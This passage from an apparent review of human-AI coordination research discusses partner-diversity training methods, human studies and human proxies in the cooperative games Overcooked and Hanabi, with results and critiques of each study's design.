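| Human games recorded per kitchen | 5 of 1,200 steps | 15 of about 1,200 steps; 38 of about 400 steps |
| Fictitious co-play pool | 96 partners from 32 runs | 24 partners from 8 runs |

Strouse and colleagues (2021) had only five games per kitchen, which they split between the training clone and the human proxy, and their clones played poorly in Counter Circuit. Liang and colleagues (2024) had about three times as much human play for that kitchen and a fictitious co-play pool a quarter of the size. These differences favoured fictitious co-play in the 2021 comparison and the clone in the 2024 one. Neither study tested with people how the amount of human data or the size of the pool affected the results, so it isn't clear how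 much either difference mattered.

The table shows no consistent advantage for human data. In Counter Circuit, the maximum-entropy agent beat the clone-trained one by 22 points without any human games. In the two-soup kitchen, the clone-trained agent beat all three agents that trained directly with artificial pools, but training with generated partners based on the maximum-entropy pool raised the score there to 88, slightly above the clone-trained agent's 85. Combining that pool with human games gave the highest score in both kitchens, though the lead over the clone-trained agent in the two-soup kitchen was not significant (p = .43).

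The CoMeDi result suggests one reason why human games helped more in the two-soup kitchen. The partners in CoMeDi's pool never learned to use tomatoes, and neither did the generative model trained on that pool. An onion cook paired with a tomato cook can leave the kitchen in a state where no soup can be made, and Liang and colleagues believe that CoMeDi therefore avoids having both in one pool. Human recordings could supply the missing tomato strategies, but so might hidden-utility self-play, which was designed for this problem and was not among the nine agents.

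Measured against the best of the nine agents, regret with human partners in Counter Circuit was at least 65 points for fictitious co-play and 15 for the maximum-entropy agent. In the two-soup kitchen, it was at least 29 for the maximum-entropy agent and 8 for the clone-trained one. The partner pool therefore affected performance a lot, even among methods designed for variety.

Small human datasets can also lead to overfitting. In an earlier round of the study, Liang and colleagues adjusted the whole generative model to the human games instead of only the decoder. The resulting agent scored 92 in Counter Circuit but only 34 in the two-soup kitchen. The researchers think the model had overfit to a handful of games. In simulation, a stronger penalty for unusual values of $z$ largely fixed the problem.

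### Choosing harder partners and changing the kitchen

GAMMA draws its partners at random, so an agent may spend much of its training with partners it already handles well. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, added a second program, the adversary, that searches for the values of $z$ that give the agent the most trouble. Their method is called GOAT. For each generated partner $p$, the adversary tries to maximise

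$$J(p,p) - J(\pi,p),$$

the partner's score with its own copy minus its score with the agent $\pi$. This approximates the agent's regret with that partner. The agent meanwhile learns to reduce the difference.

When the researchers trained an adversary only to lower the joint score, it chose useless partners, such as ones that stood in a corner. The regret objective gives the adversary no gain for choosing such a partner, because the partner also scores nothing when paired with a copy of itself. The researchers also kept the generative model frozen, so the adversary could choose among partners learned from cooperative games but could not train them to sabotage.

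Forty people each played one game with each of six agents. In the two-soup kitchen, GOAT scored 38% more than the previous best method. In Counter Circuit, its score did not differ significantly from those of the maximum-entropy agent or GAMMA trained on the same population. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that all three were close to the best possible score there. The 2024 results make that doubtful, because adding human data had raised the score in the same kitchen from 81 to 91. GOAT outscored the clone-trained agent in both kitchens without using human games, but the study did not test the version of GAMMA that combines artificial and human data, so it does not show whether human data would still help.

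The p-values in this study are hard to trust. One is about $10^{-180}$, which 40 people playing one game with each agent could hardly produce, so the tests probably treated many measurements from the same game as independent. The 38% difference is large, but it is probably more uncertain than the published tests show. Participants' ratings were less clear-cut. They rated GOAT as more adaptable in the two-soup kitchen than in Counter Circuit, and about as frustrating as the other agents.

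*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* changed the kitchens in which the partners trained. The researchers trained six self-play agents across generated kitchens and saved early, middle and late versions of each, giving 18 partners. The final agent then trained with these partners, also in generated kitchens, and learned to predict the next state of the game.

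In the test mentioned earlier, 73 people each played with six agents in random order. The new agent scored significantly higher than the other five, which included fictitious co-play, the maximum-entropy agent, CoMeDi and the self-play agent trained on varied kitchens. The first three of these had trained in the test kitchens, but the new agent had not. People also rated the new agent as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in the way.

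A more varied pool does not easily explain this result, because the new pool produced the agent that did best with people but had the lowest measured variety. The researchers measured how much the partners' action probabilities differed in the same situation, with 0 meaning that they all act alike. The new pool averaged 0.30 across the five standard kitchens, compared with 0.31 for fictitious co-play, 0.34 for the maximum-entropy population and 0.43 for CoMeDi. The measure counts harmless differences in route as variety, a weakness that Sarkar and colleagues described.

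The varied kitchens and the prediction task may have mattered more than the varied partners. In simulation, the agent scored clearly lower without the prediction task, but the researchers did not test that version with people. The varied partners seem to have taught the agent something about skill. A classifier could estimate from the agent's internal state whether an artificial partner was an early, middle or late version. In games with people, the same classifier tended to label the more experienced players as late versions.

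Not all new methods of training with varied partners are tested with people. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, reward an agent for behaving consistently with similar partners and differently with dissimilar ones. They report better results than earlier methods, but they tested with simulated partners and human proxies.

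### High scores with little cooperation

All these studies rank agents mainly by score, which can be high even when the two cooks ignore each other. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, propose a measure of how much one player's work depends on the other's. They describe each action by the conditions it requires and the conditions it creates. Two actions are interdependent if one player's action creates a condition that the other player's later action requires:

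$$\text{add}(a_j^{t}) \subseteq \text{pre}(a_i^{t+k}), \qquad i \neq j.$$

If one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, the second action depends on the first. The measure counts this as constructive only if the onion ends up in a delivered soup and the cooks aren't just passing it back and forth.

Suppose two cooks in Counter Circuit each carry their own onions around the counter, fill their own pot and serve their own soup. If each delivers four soups, the pair earns 160 points with no constructive handovers. Now suppose one cook passes onions across the counter while the other cooks and serves. If this faster method yields ten soups, the pair earns 200 points with 30 handovers, three for each soup.

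An agent that has learned only to work alone would look good in a test with people who also work alone, but the 160-point score would not show how it does with a person who tries to cooperate. If a person starts leaving onions on the counter for the agent and it ignores the onions, the person's effort is wasted and the pair may deliver only the agent's four soups.

Biswas and colleagues tested agents trained with four population methods: fictitious co-play, a maximum-entropy population, hidden-utility self-play and COLE. The final sample included 31 of the 36 students they recruited. In Counter Circuit, where one cook can do everything, COLE had the highest average score with people, 76 points. That is nearly four soups, which take about eleven onions, yet its games averaged only 1.9 constructive handovers. The other three agents averaged 0.9 to 1.4. Across games in this kitchen, score and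 constructive handovers were only weakly correlated (r = .19).

In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can deliver a soup alone, the correlation was .81. Much of that follows from the layout, because each soup takes four handovers across the counter, three for onions and one for a dish. COLE's average of 56.87 points there equals 2.84 soups, which would take 11.37 handovers, exactly the average the researchers measured. The new measure therefore adds little information to the score in this layout.

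The results are more informative in Counter Circuit, where the researchers also counted how often an agent failed to use an opening that a person had created, such as an onion left within reach. COLE missed 70% of these openings, hidden-utility self-play 81%, the maximum-entropy agent 82% and fictitious co-play 98%. Some of the openings may not have been invitations, since a person might put an onion down just to free their hands.

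A test with a scripted partner avoids that ambiguity. The script kept placing onions on the counter for the agent to cook. Agents trained with fictitious co-play and hidden-utility self-play never used them constructively. The maximum-entropy agent averaged 0.83 constructive handovers, while a pair in which both players followed the passing strategy would have made 6.59.

The measure leaves out other ways of cooperating, such as keeping out of a partner's path or choosing the pot they are not using, so an agent with a low count may still be a good teammate. But the low counts do show that training with these pools did not reliably teach agents to join in when a partner began passing onions, a strategy that agents rarely need if both cooks can earn points alone. In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues added a reward for constructive handovers to three of the training methods. Handovers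 increased and the game score stayed about the same, but the researchers did not test the retrained agents with people.

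## Repeated play in Overcooked, where people and agents adapt to each other

A person who keeps leaving onions on the counter for an agent that ignores them will probably give up after a few games and cook alone. The pair's score may then rise even though the agent has not changed. Most of the studies described so far could not detect this, because each person played only a game or two with an agent before switching to a different agent or kitchen.

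### Three kinds of change behind one score

When a pair's score rises over several games, the person may be learning the game, such as the controls and the recipe. They may also be learning the agent's habits, such as always using the top pot. If the agent remembers earlier play, it may also be adapting to the person.

Researchers can isolate the agent's part by comparing games in which it keeps its memory of earlier games with games in which that memory is wiped. If the agent's policy is fixed and its memory is wiped, any lasting change from one game to the next must start with the person. To separate what the person learns about the game from what they learn about their partner, researchers can swap in an unfamiliar partner of similar skill after several games. Any improvement that remains after the swap comes from knowing the game, and the rest came from knowing the old partner. Practice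 with other partners beforehand also helps, because the person then has less to learn about the game.

None of this is possible if each person plays one short game with each agent in random order. The person never gets a second game in which to use what they learned about an agent, and the agent has only a minute or so to adjust. The random order spreads the person's growing skill evenly across the agents, which makes the ranking fairer but hides the learning.

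Playing more rounds doesn't solve the problem if people keep switching between agents. In *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025), 59 people played 45-second rounds with two agents. Each person compared the agents twice in each of the five standard kitchens, with the kitchens and partners in random order. They played ten rounds with each agent, but a habit picked up from one could carry over into the next round with the other. This design can show which agent people do better with after brief play, but not what happens as they get to know an agent.

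Few studies follow both people and AI agents over time. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works on people working with AI systems, in settings that ranged from games and robots to group discussions. In 23 of them, neither side adapted. Eight covered AI systems that adapt to people, 12 covered people who adapt to AI, and only seven covered mutual adaptation. Only 11 of the 50 observed more than one episode. Moghaddam and Alipour chose works to cover a wide range of mechanisms, so these counts are not rates for the whole field. One of the seven works on mutual adaptation is a theoretical account of how it happens across whole populations, so fewer than seven measured it.

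### How the number of rounds can reverse a ranking

Suppose an agent and a person each choose A or B in every round. They earn 1 point each if both choose A, 2 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. The person has a 90% chance of choosing A in the first round. After each round, the person becomes 20 percentage points more likely to choose whatever the agent just played, up to 100%. The table compares an agent that always plays A with one that always plays B.

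| Round | Always A: expected points | Always B: chance that the person plays B | Always B: expected points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 30% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 70% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 90% | 1.8 |
| Total after 5 | 4.9 | | 5.0 |
| Total after 10 | 9.9 | | 15.0 |

In a study that stopped after four rounds, always playing A would look better, by 3.9 points to 3.2. After ten rounds, that choice has a regret of at least 5.1 points.

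An agent trained with a frozen partner that plays A 90% of the time would never try B, because with that partner B earns 0.2 points a round and A earns 0.9. A more varied pool of frozen partners would not help. An agent trained with such a pool might learn to recognise what kind of partner it has, but it would classify this person as someone who plays A, and play A too.

Whether B outscores A depends on how quickly the person changes. If the person shifts by only 10 points a round, B's total does not exceed A's until the ninth round. If the person never shifts, B earns 2 points over ten rounds, compared with 9 for A. A wrong assumption about how fast people learn can therefore lower the score substantially.

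### Twenty episodes with the same partner

*CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) reports two studies in which people played 20 episodes with the same partner in a copy of the Cramped Room kitchen. The partner was a self-play agent with a fixed policy in the first study and another person in the second. The researchers recruited 29 people for the first study and 20 pairs for the second through Mechanical Turk. After they excluded people who were almost entirely inactive or had left the page, 23 people and 18 pairs remained.

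The human pairs improved steadily over the 20 episodes, while the human-AI pairs showed no statistically significant change. Two copies of the agent delivered about 7.5 soups per episode, far more than the human-AI pairs. Over time, people playing with the agent did deliver more of the soups themselves, apparently because they preferred serving to filling the pot. Since the agent's policy was fixed, this change must have started with the people.

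McDonald and Gonzalez think people kept learning but the agent's skill masked it. The agent can do most of the work alone, so a better human partner adds little, whereas two people have to work out a routine from nothing.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the human-AI pairs were well below 7.5 soups and had room to improve. People may have taken over deliveries that the agent would otherwise have made, which wouldn't make soup cook any faster in the kitchen's only pot. Tiredness could also have cancelled out some learning, though the human pairs played just as many episodes and still improved.

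The result gives little support to the 2019 guess that people learn to work well with whichever agent they get. In this kitchen, people adjusted to a self-play agent for 20 episodes, but their scores didn't rise. However, this is only one kitchen, and an agent can easily run it alone.

The comparison with human pairs has limits too. The researchers recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people at random, and they present the studies as demonstrations of their software. The human pairs were also both learning the game and getting used to each other, so their improvement could have come from either. Swapping partners after the twentieth episode would have helped separate the two effects.

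People don't always improve with repetition. The same researchers also had people play a competitive two-player volleyball video game, and measured skill by rally length. Over 30 points, rallies hardly got longer, either for the 20 people who played against an AI or for the 11 human pairs. The researchers suggest that the game was too fast and its physics too unfamiliar for people to improve much in that time.

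### Training with partners that adapt

Biswas and colleagues built NestRL to give an agent partners that respond to it over several episodes. They used the three-recipe kitchen described earlier, where each recipe needs an ingredient from both sides of the room and the cooks cannot talk. NestRL trains agents in levels:

- Level 0 consists of three scripted cooks, each of which makes only one recipe.
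- Level 1 consists of networks trained with all three scripted cooks. A level-1 network doesn't know which cook it has, so it learns to wait and see. In episodes where the pair got as far as plating food, it committed to a recipe after the scripted cook 85.5% of the time.
- Level 2 is the final agent, which trains with ten level-1 networks whose weights no longer change.

The level-1 partners' weights are frozen, but their memory carries over between the five episodes of a round, so the agent's actions in one episode can change how its partner plays in the next. These partners are learning only in the sense that they learn about their teammate within a round, and they don't get better at the game.

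Because its training partners wait, the final agent learns to go first. With level-1 partners it had not met before, it committed first in 79.6% of episodes. When it did, the partner's first ingredient belonged to the same recipe 84% of the time. Agents trained only with scripted cooks committed first in 23% to 46% of episodes, which fits the mutual waiting described earlier.

The researchers also retrained the five existing methods with level-1 partners, which raised their success with adaptive simulated partners from 35–56% to 68–92%. NestRL's network went from 63% to 82%. Since every network improved, the change of training partners probably mattered more than the design of the network. But the test partners came from the same procedure as the training partners, which gave the retrained agents an advantage.

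An agent can take the lead without training with adaptive partners. OpenAI's language model GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 89% of episodes with the same kind of partner without any practice. But it succeeded in only 33% of episodes in a larger kitchen with six recipes, where each partner could make only two and the agent had to find out which. An agent trained with NestRL succeeded in 77% of episodes there.

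In that kitchen, the NestRL agent used its first ingredient to test what its partner could make. The partner responded after a median of 12 steps when it could use the ingredient and 29 when it could not. In 61% of episodes with a wrong first choice, the agent switched to something the partner could make. Only 21% of those episodes succeeded, but none succeeded without a switch.

In the human study, 25 participants played with NestRL and PACE, an existing method that also adapts to its partner but had trained with the scripted cooks. Participants first practised with rule-based partners for 11 episodes. They then played two rounds of five episodes with each agent, and the order of the agents varied between participants.

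Pairs completed a recipe in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = .024). Success rose within a round with NestRL but stayed roughly level with PACE (p = .008 for the difference in trends). Participants also rated NestRL more adaptive, at 4.42 out of 7 compared with 2.56 for PACE (p = .018).

Learning the game is unlikely to explain the difference in trends, because participants had already practised and would have used any further skill with both agents. But the study can't show whether the agent adapted to the person or the person learned to follow the agent. With simulated partners, NestRL succeeded largely by leading while its partner followed. If people followed it too, they may have credited the agent with adapting when they did much of the adapting themselves. Testing a version of NestRL that kept no memory between episodes would help settle this.

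It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from the training partners. In simulation, PACE reached 83% after it was retrained with adaptive partners, about the same as NestRL, but people played only with the original PACE. A study in which people also played with the retrained PACE would show whether its original training partners had been the problem.

### Agents that work out a partner's style during play

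An agent can also adapt to people without training with partners that learn. But as in the earlier signalling game, training with a varied pool may produce one general policy for all partners instead. Ni and colleagues think such a policy is easier to find, because adapting takes several strategies and enough memory to tell partners apart. Two recent methods push the agent to respond to its particular partner.

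Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, treat adaptation as a prediction problem. They took 36 partners with different hidden preferences, made in the same way as for hidden-utility self-play, and trained a best response to each. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on records of these pairs. The network sees five past episodes $C$ with one partner and a current situation $s$, and learns to predict the action $\hat a$ that this partner's best response would take. It does this by minimising

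$$-\log p(\hat a \mid s, C).$$

When CooT is paired with a new partner, its record of past episodes is empty. It adds each completed episode and eventually drops the oldest, while its weights stay the same. The training partners are varied, but their preferences are fixed and they do not learn. The network learns to recognise and respond to a partner's style, but not how its response might change that style.

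With unfamiliar simulated partners, CooT improved over the first 15 episodes and then stayed steady. The researchers also tested a sudden change by swapping in a partner with a different preference, such as avoiding dishes. CooT took one to six episodes to reach its usual score with the new partner. CooT can therefore recover from a switch, but a person who is learning changes gradually, and partly in response to the agent.

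In the study with people, 36 participants each played 32 rounds in Coordination Ring, eight in a row with each of four agents, in random order. The table compares average scores with human and simulated partners in this kitchen. The imitation agent copies the best-response agents and has no memory of earlier episodes.

| Agent | With simulated partners | With people |
|---|---:|---:|
| CooT | 38.3 | 63.5 |
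| Maximum-entropy population | 40.3 | 53.0 |
| Hidden-utility self-play | 41.1 | 40.5 |
| Imitation of best responses | 26.2 | 51.0 |

Results with simulated partners poorly predicted how the agents would rank with people. In simulation, the top three agents scored almost the same and the imitation agent was far behind. With people, CooT came first and the imitation agent outscored hidden-utility self-play by about 10 points. The simulated test partners had hidden preferences of the kind that hidden-utility self-play trains with, which may have raised that method's scores in simulation.

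Half of the participants chose CooT as the best partner. Its adaptivity rating was only slightly higher than the maximum-entropy agent's (3.1 versus 2.9), and an average over eight rounds doesn't show whether a pair improved or was good from the start. In written comments, though, people mentioned adaptation more often for CooT than for any other agent.

TALENTS, the method in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), adapts within a single game. Like GAMMA, it starts with a generative model of artificial players. It then sorts their styles into $K$ clusters and trains an agent with partners generated from one cluster at a time. The agent receives its partner's cluster label during training, so it can learn a suitable response to each cluster.

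With a person, TALENTS has to work out the cluster from what they do. Each cluster $c$ has a weight $w_c$ and predicts the person's next action. Once the person has acted, the program updates the weights:

$$\tilde w_c \propto w_c\, e^{-\eta \ell_c}, \qquad w_c \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

Here $\ell_c$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that cluster $c$ assigned to the person's action, so clusters that predict well gain weight. The agent plays its response to the cluster with the highest weight. If $\eta$ is 1, the first step is Bayes' rule. The second step gives every cluster a small minimum weight, which lets the agent switch quickly to another cluster.

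With five clusters, $\alpha$ at 0.05 and $\eta$ at 1, no weight can fall below 0.01. If the person changes style, and the cluster that fits the new style gives each action twice the probability that the leading cluster does, the better-fitting cluster will take the lead within about seven actions. Without the minimum, a cluster that had given each action half the leader's probability for 100 actions would need about another 100 to catch up. In a simulated test that replaced the partner halfway through a game, the agent without this second step failed to adjust and scored less in the second half.

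The training partners are again varied, but they don't learn. TALENTS can follow a person who changes style, but it has not learned to predict how its own play might cause the change. According to the paper, the method also works only with people whose behaviour resembles something in the training data.

In the study with people, 119 participants each played three four-minute games in one of three kitchens, one game each with TALENTS, GAMMA and an ordinary best response to the pool. Pairs scored significantly higher with TALENTS than with either of the others. People also rated TALENTS above the ordinary best response for trust and for how smoothly the team worked. Four minutes is long enough for the agent to adjust, but each person played with each agent only once, so the study can't show what happens when people come back to an agent they know.

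| Method | Training partners | Do they learn about the agent between episodes? | Play with one agent in the human study |
|---|---|---|---|
| NestRL | Ten frozen networks with memory | Yes, within a round of five | Two rounds of five episodes |
| CooT | 36 partners with fixed preferences | No | Eight rounds in a row |
| TALENTS | Partners generated from clusters of artificial play | No | One four-minute game |

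In the game with A and B, both CooT and TALENTS would probably identify a partner who plays A and settle on A. NestRL trains with partners it can influence, so it at least has an incentive to try B. No study has tested all three with the same people, so we don't know how often this difference matters in Overcooked.

### When people make up for an agent's faults

Training agents to adapt may seem less important if people adapt to them. Once people had learned to avoid the corner that the 2019 self-play agent always used in Cramped Room, its habit probably did little harm to the pair's performance. In the game with A and B, the agent that earns 15 points never adjusts, so the person does all the adapting. An agent that looks clumsy in a first game may therefore be a good partner by the tenth.

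People can adapt to an agent over repeated play. This is a fair objection to judging agents only on first encounters, but it depends on people adapting successfully. In the CoGrid study, people kept changing what they did over 20 episodes without scoring more. In the NestRL study, they played five episodes in a row with PACE, and their success rate stayed at about half. People can easily work around an agent that always takes the same path, but it is harder to work around one that waits for them to choose a recipe and then misreads their choice.

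Even when people make up for an agent's fault, the score doesn't measure the burden on them. They have to watch the agent, work out its habits and perhaps give up the way they would rather play. In the NestRL study, participants reported more effort with PACE than with NestRL (6.78 and 5.60 out of 7) and more frustration (6.24 and 4.32). These ratings don't isolate the work of adapting, because pairs also failed more often with PACE and failing is itself frustrating. The delivery counts in the CoGrid study don't isolate it either, because someone who serves more soups may be carrying fewer onions.

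It is sometimes fine for the person to do most of the adapting. Many people would accept moving from A to B because it doubles what the pair can score in each round. But someone with a reason to prefer A, like the cook who dislikes onions, may not think the extra points are worth it. Adapting can also do harm over longer periods. Moghaddam and Alipour point to evidence that repeated exposure to AI advice can erode the knowledge that made a person useful alongside the AI.

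Researchers could report scores for early and late games separately, along with how much each side changed its behaviour. Early scores matter most for someone who will meet the agent only once. If late scores are high but only the person has adapted, the next person to play with that agent will have to adapt too.

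## Stand-ins for human players in Hanabi and what people think of AI partners

Testing a Hanabi agent with people is slow because researchers have to recruit players, match them and wait while they play. In 2025, Dizdarević and colleagues launched the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, which uses human proxies in place of people. Each team registers an agent, which plays 1,000 games with the proxies. Hanabi players see each other's cards but not their own, and use a limited supply of hints to build five coloured stacks in order. The maximum score is 25, but a third wrong play ends the game with a score of zero.

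### Making the proxies

The proxies started from records of 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live, a website for Hanabi players. All the players followed the H-Group conventions, a written collection of strategies that covers, for example, when a hint means "play this card" and when it means "don't discard it".

The researchers started with behaviour cloning, training networks with a memory to predict a player's next action from everything that player had seen so far in the game. They shuffled the colours at random during training, because the colours are interchangeable in Hanabi, and kept the version of each network that scored highest when playing with a copy of itself.

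The clones sometimes played very badly. When playing with copies of themselves, the two clones for two-player games scored zero in 11% and 18% of games, and the two for three-player games scored zero in 76% and 66%.

The second step, human-regularised reinforcement learning, made the clones sturdier. Each one continued training in self-play with the objective given earlier, which adds a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, for moving away from the clone. Written out, the penalty is

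$$\sum_a p_{\text{clone}}(a)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{clone}}(a)}{p_{\text{new}}(a)}.$$

It compares the probabilities that the clone and the new policy give to each action $a$ at the same point in a game. It is zero when they agree, and it grows when the new policy stops doing what the clone often did.

Suppose the clone would give a hint 70% of the time and discard 30% of the time. If the new policy swaps the two probabilities, the penalty is 0.34. If it hints only 1% of the time, the penalty rises to 2.6. The policy can therefore shift between common human actions with a fairly small penalty, but the penalty is large if it nearly abandons one. Training averages this penalty over the situations that come up in self-play, though, so a human habit that matters only in rare situations has little effect on it.

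To test the penalty's effect, the researchers trained a separate two-player clone and continued its training with different values of $\lambda$. The table shows each agent's results over 5,000 self-play games and how often its most likely action matched the human player's in games held out from training.

| $\lambda$ | Zero-score games | Perfect games | Human actions matched |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
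| 0 | 0 | 143 | 33% |
| 0.08 | 0 | 1,351 | 57% |
| 0.20 | 0 | 1,821 | 64% |
| 0.30 | 3 | 1,564 | 66% |
| 0.70 | 113 | 1,166 | 67% |

Without the penalty, the agent drifted from human play and coordinated poorly with the clone it started from. With a very strong penalty, it matched people about as well as the clone did but kept some of the clone's tendency to lose whole games. For the final proxies, the researchers used penalty values of 0.2 and 0.3 in two-player games and 0.1 and 0.15 in three-player games.

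### How closely the proxies match the records

The four finished proxies scored zero in 0.04% to 0.34% of games played with copies of themselves. The two-player proxies averaged 22.6 and 23.0 points, close to the human average of 23.1 in the records.

In recorded two-player games that the proxies had not trained on, their most likely action matched the person's 63% of the time, slightly less often than the clones' did. The person's action was among the proxy's two most likely choices 82% of the time and among its four most likely 95% of the time. Several moves can be reasonable in the same Hanabi position, so many of the mismatches are probably not mistakes. In three-player games, the proxies' most likely action matched the person's only about 44% of the time.

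The proxies also hinted about as often as people did. People hinted on 47% of the turns when a hint was available in the two-player records, and the proxies did so on 45% and 48%. The proxies also had about as much information as people did about the cards they played. These averages would reveal a proxy that had stopped hinting, but not one that hinted as often as people did and whose hints had different meanings.

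Pairing the proxies with the original clones is a better test of whether the proxies kept the clones' conventions. One three-player clone averaged 7.2 points with its own copies but 18.9 with two proxies. An agent trained from the same clone without the penalty averaged 4.0 with its own copies and only 6.9 with two proxies. The proxies had evidently kept conventions that the clone could use. The researchers also reviewed every move of one proxy game and judged that 88% followed the H-Group conventions. In that game, one player failed to play a blue 3 on three of its turns, then played it after another hint.

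All these checks compare the proxies with recorded games or with other programs. The study included no games between proxies and people, though Dizdarević and colleagues say the final validation requires such games.

### Which players the proxies stand for

The records come from one community and from games that went well. The lowest score in the two-player records is 1, so they contain no games that ended in three wrong plays. Other samples of human play are quite different. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) analysed 425 other games from hanab.live, played by people of all skill levels, with an average score of 18.5. A set of about 240,000 games from BoardGameArena, a more general gaming site, averaged 15.9. The proxies therefore resemble experienced players who share a written system and almost never lose a whole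 game, and they are poor substitutes for beginners or tired experts.

Dizdarević and colleagues respond to the criticism of narrowness by arguing that the H-Group conventions include many strategies, which players combine differently depending on their skill. This gives the proxies some variety, but only within one system of conventions.

A clone may also lose that system's rarer conventions. Fukushima and Puphal trained one on 1,700 of the challenge's public games. For each card played, they calculated the chance of an error from the literal information in the hints and the visible cards, then compared this with how often such plays failed. When playing a card right after their partner hinted the colour of a different card, people failed 61 percentage points less often than the literal information predicted, but the clone failed about 6 points more often. The clone did keep the most common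 convention, playing a card as soon as the partner hints its colour.

The test may exaggerate the loss. Every game between two copies of this clone scored zero, so the researchers paired it with an agent trained by off-belief learning, a method that starts from the literal content of moves and adds interpretation in stages. That agent rarely makes indirect plays and probably doesn't intend its hints that way, so even a perfect copy of a person might have read too much into them. The rare conventions may also have survived in the challenge's own proxies, which Fukushima and Puphal did not measure. Those proxies learned from far more games, and Fukushima and Puphal found that clones preserve more as the data grow.

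The proxies do not learn between games, and Dizdarević and colleagues describe the challenge as one-sided because only the AI agent adapts. They rightly note that a proxy can still respond to unexpected moves within a game, so it is more than a script. But the recorded players all had partners who followed the H-Group system, so the records contain little evidence of how people respond to partners who don't.

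### How agents score with the proxies

The researchers released only a small part of their records to encourage methods that need little human data. The table shows their first two-player results, from 2025. Agents that used human data had 1,000 games to train on.

| Agent | Human games used | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Off-belief learning | No | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to a clone | Yes | 19.41 | 20 |
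| Fictitious co-play | No | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | No | 13.91 | 19 |
| Human-regularised reinforcement learning | Yes | 12.76 | 15 |
| Self-play | No | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions in writing | No | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 5.43 | 0 |
| Clone | Yes | 2.12 | 0 |

The proxies averaged 22.76 with each other. Relative to that score, off-belief learning has a regret of at least 1.7 points with these partners, and fictitious co-play has a regret of almost 9. Fictitious co-play had a large pool of 144 partners saved from 36 training runs, although the researchers trained the final agent only once. Unskilled partners helped it in Overcooked, where much of the difficulty is coping with slow or clumsy play. In Hanabi, each self-play run also develops its own meanings for hints, and adding more runs is unlikely to produce the H-Group system.

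Predicting human actions and cooperating with the proxies turned out to be quite different abilities. The clone matched 46% of human actions, the most of any agent trained on the small dataset, but scored about 2 points with the proxies. The best response to that clone matched only 25% but scored 19.41.

More human data would probably help. A best response to a clone of the full records scored 22.59, about 3 points more than a best response to a clone of 1,000 games. Part of that gain may be specific to the test, because the proxies used as test partners came from the same records.

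The language model DeepSeek-R1 scored about 4.5 points higher when given a written description of the conventions, but at least half of its two-player games still ended with a score of zero. With three players, it averaged 14.62, the highest score among the agents without access to the full records. However, it played only 100 games, and that comparison left out off-belief learning. DeepSeek-R1 is also nearly two years old, and language models have improved greatly since, so its scores are a weak guide to how a current model would do.

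### A human-regularised agent with real players

Three years before the challenge, *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested how well agents built from records of human games play with people. Its agent, piKL3, started from a clone of the players in the BoardGameArena games. Hu, Wu and colleagues suspected that a plain clone underestimates how well good players play, and that a best response to it learns tricks that work only on the clone.

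They first made a stronger model of human play by combining the clone with search. A simulated player estimates the final score $Q(a)$ that each action would lead to by playing out many possible continuations, and then favours actions according to

$$P(a) \propto p_{\text{clone}}(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

A large $\lambda$ keeps the player close to the clone, while a small one gives more weight to the expected score. The researchers generated 250,000 games with a range of $\lambda$ values and trained a new network to imitate them, to get simulated players of different strengths. They then trained a best response to these players, with a small pull towards the clone so that it would avoid moves people would find strange. During real games, the finished agent searched ahead to avoid disastrous mistakes.

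In the first experiment, 56 testers each played one game with piKL3, one with an ordinary best response to the clone, and one with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. The researchers hid which partner was which, and both agents paused longer over uncertain moves so that their timing would not give them away. The table shows average scores, grouped by how testers rated their own skill. Two newcomers are included only in the total.

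| Testers | With a human expert | With the ordinary best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All (56) | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Intermediate players (23) | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| Experts (14) | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that both agents outperformed the human experts, but that lead is uncertain because the standard errors for the full group are about 1.3 to 1.5 points. The difference between types of tester is much larger. Experts did far better with another expert than with either agent, probably because they shared conventions, while beginners did worst with the experts. A proxy made only from expert games could not have revealed this difference.

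In the second experiment, experts played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents and knowing which was which. They averaged 22.2 points with piKL3 and had perfect games 32% of the time, compared with 21.2 points and 23% with the ordinary best response. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = .097 for points and p = .058 for perfect games), so the experiment offers only tentative support for piKL3. The researchers lacked the budget to test its three parts separately.

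The ordinary best response shows that a single score with a model is a poor guide to how an agent will do with people. It averaged 23.2 points with the clone it had trained with, but its score dropped by 6.5 points with the mixed group of testers and by 2.0 with the experts in the second experiment. The experts were more skilled and had several games to get used to the agent, and either difference could have reduced the drop.

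### What makes people rate a partner highly

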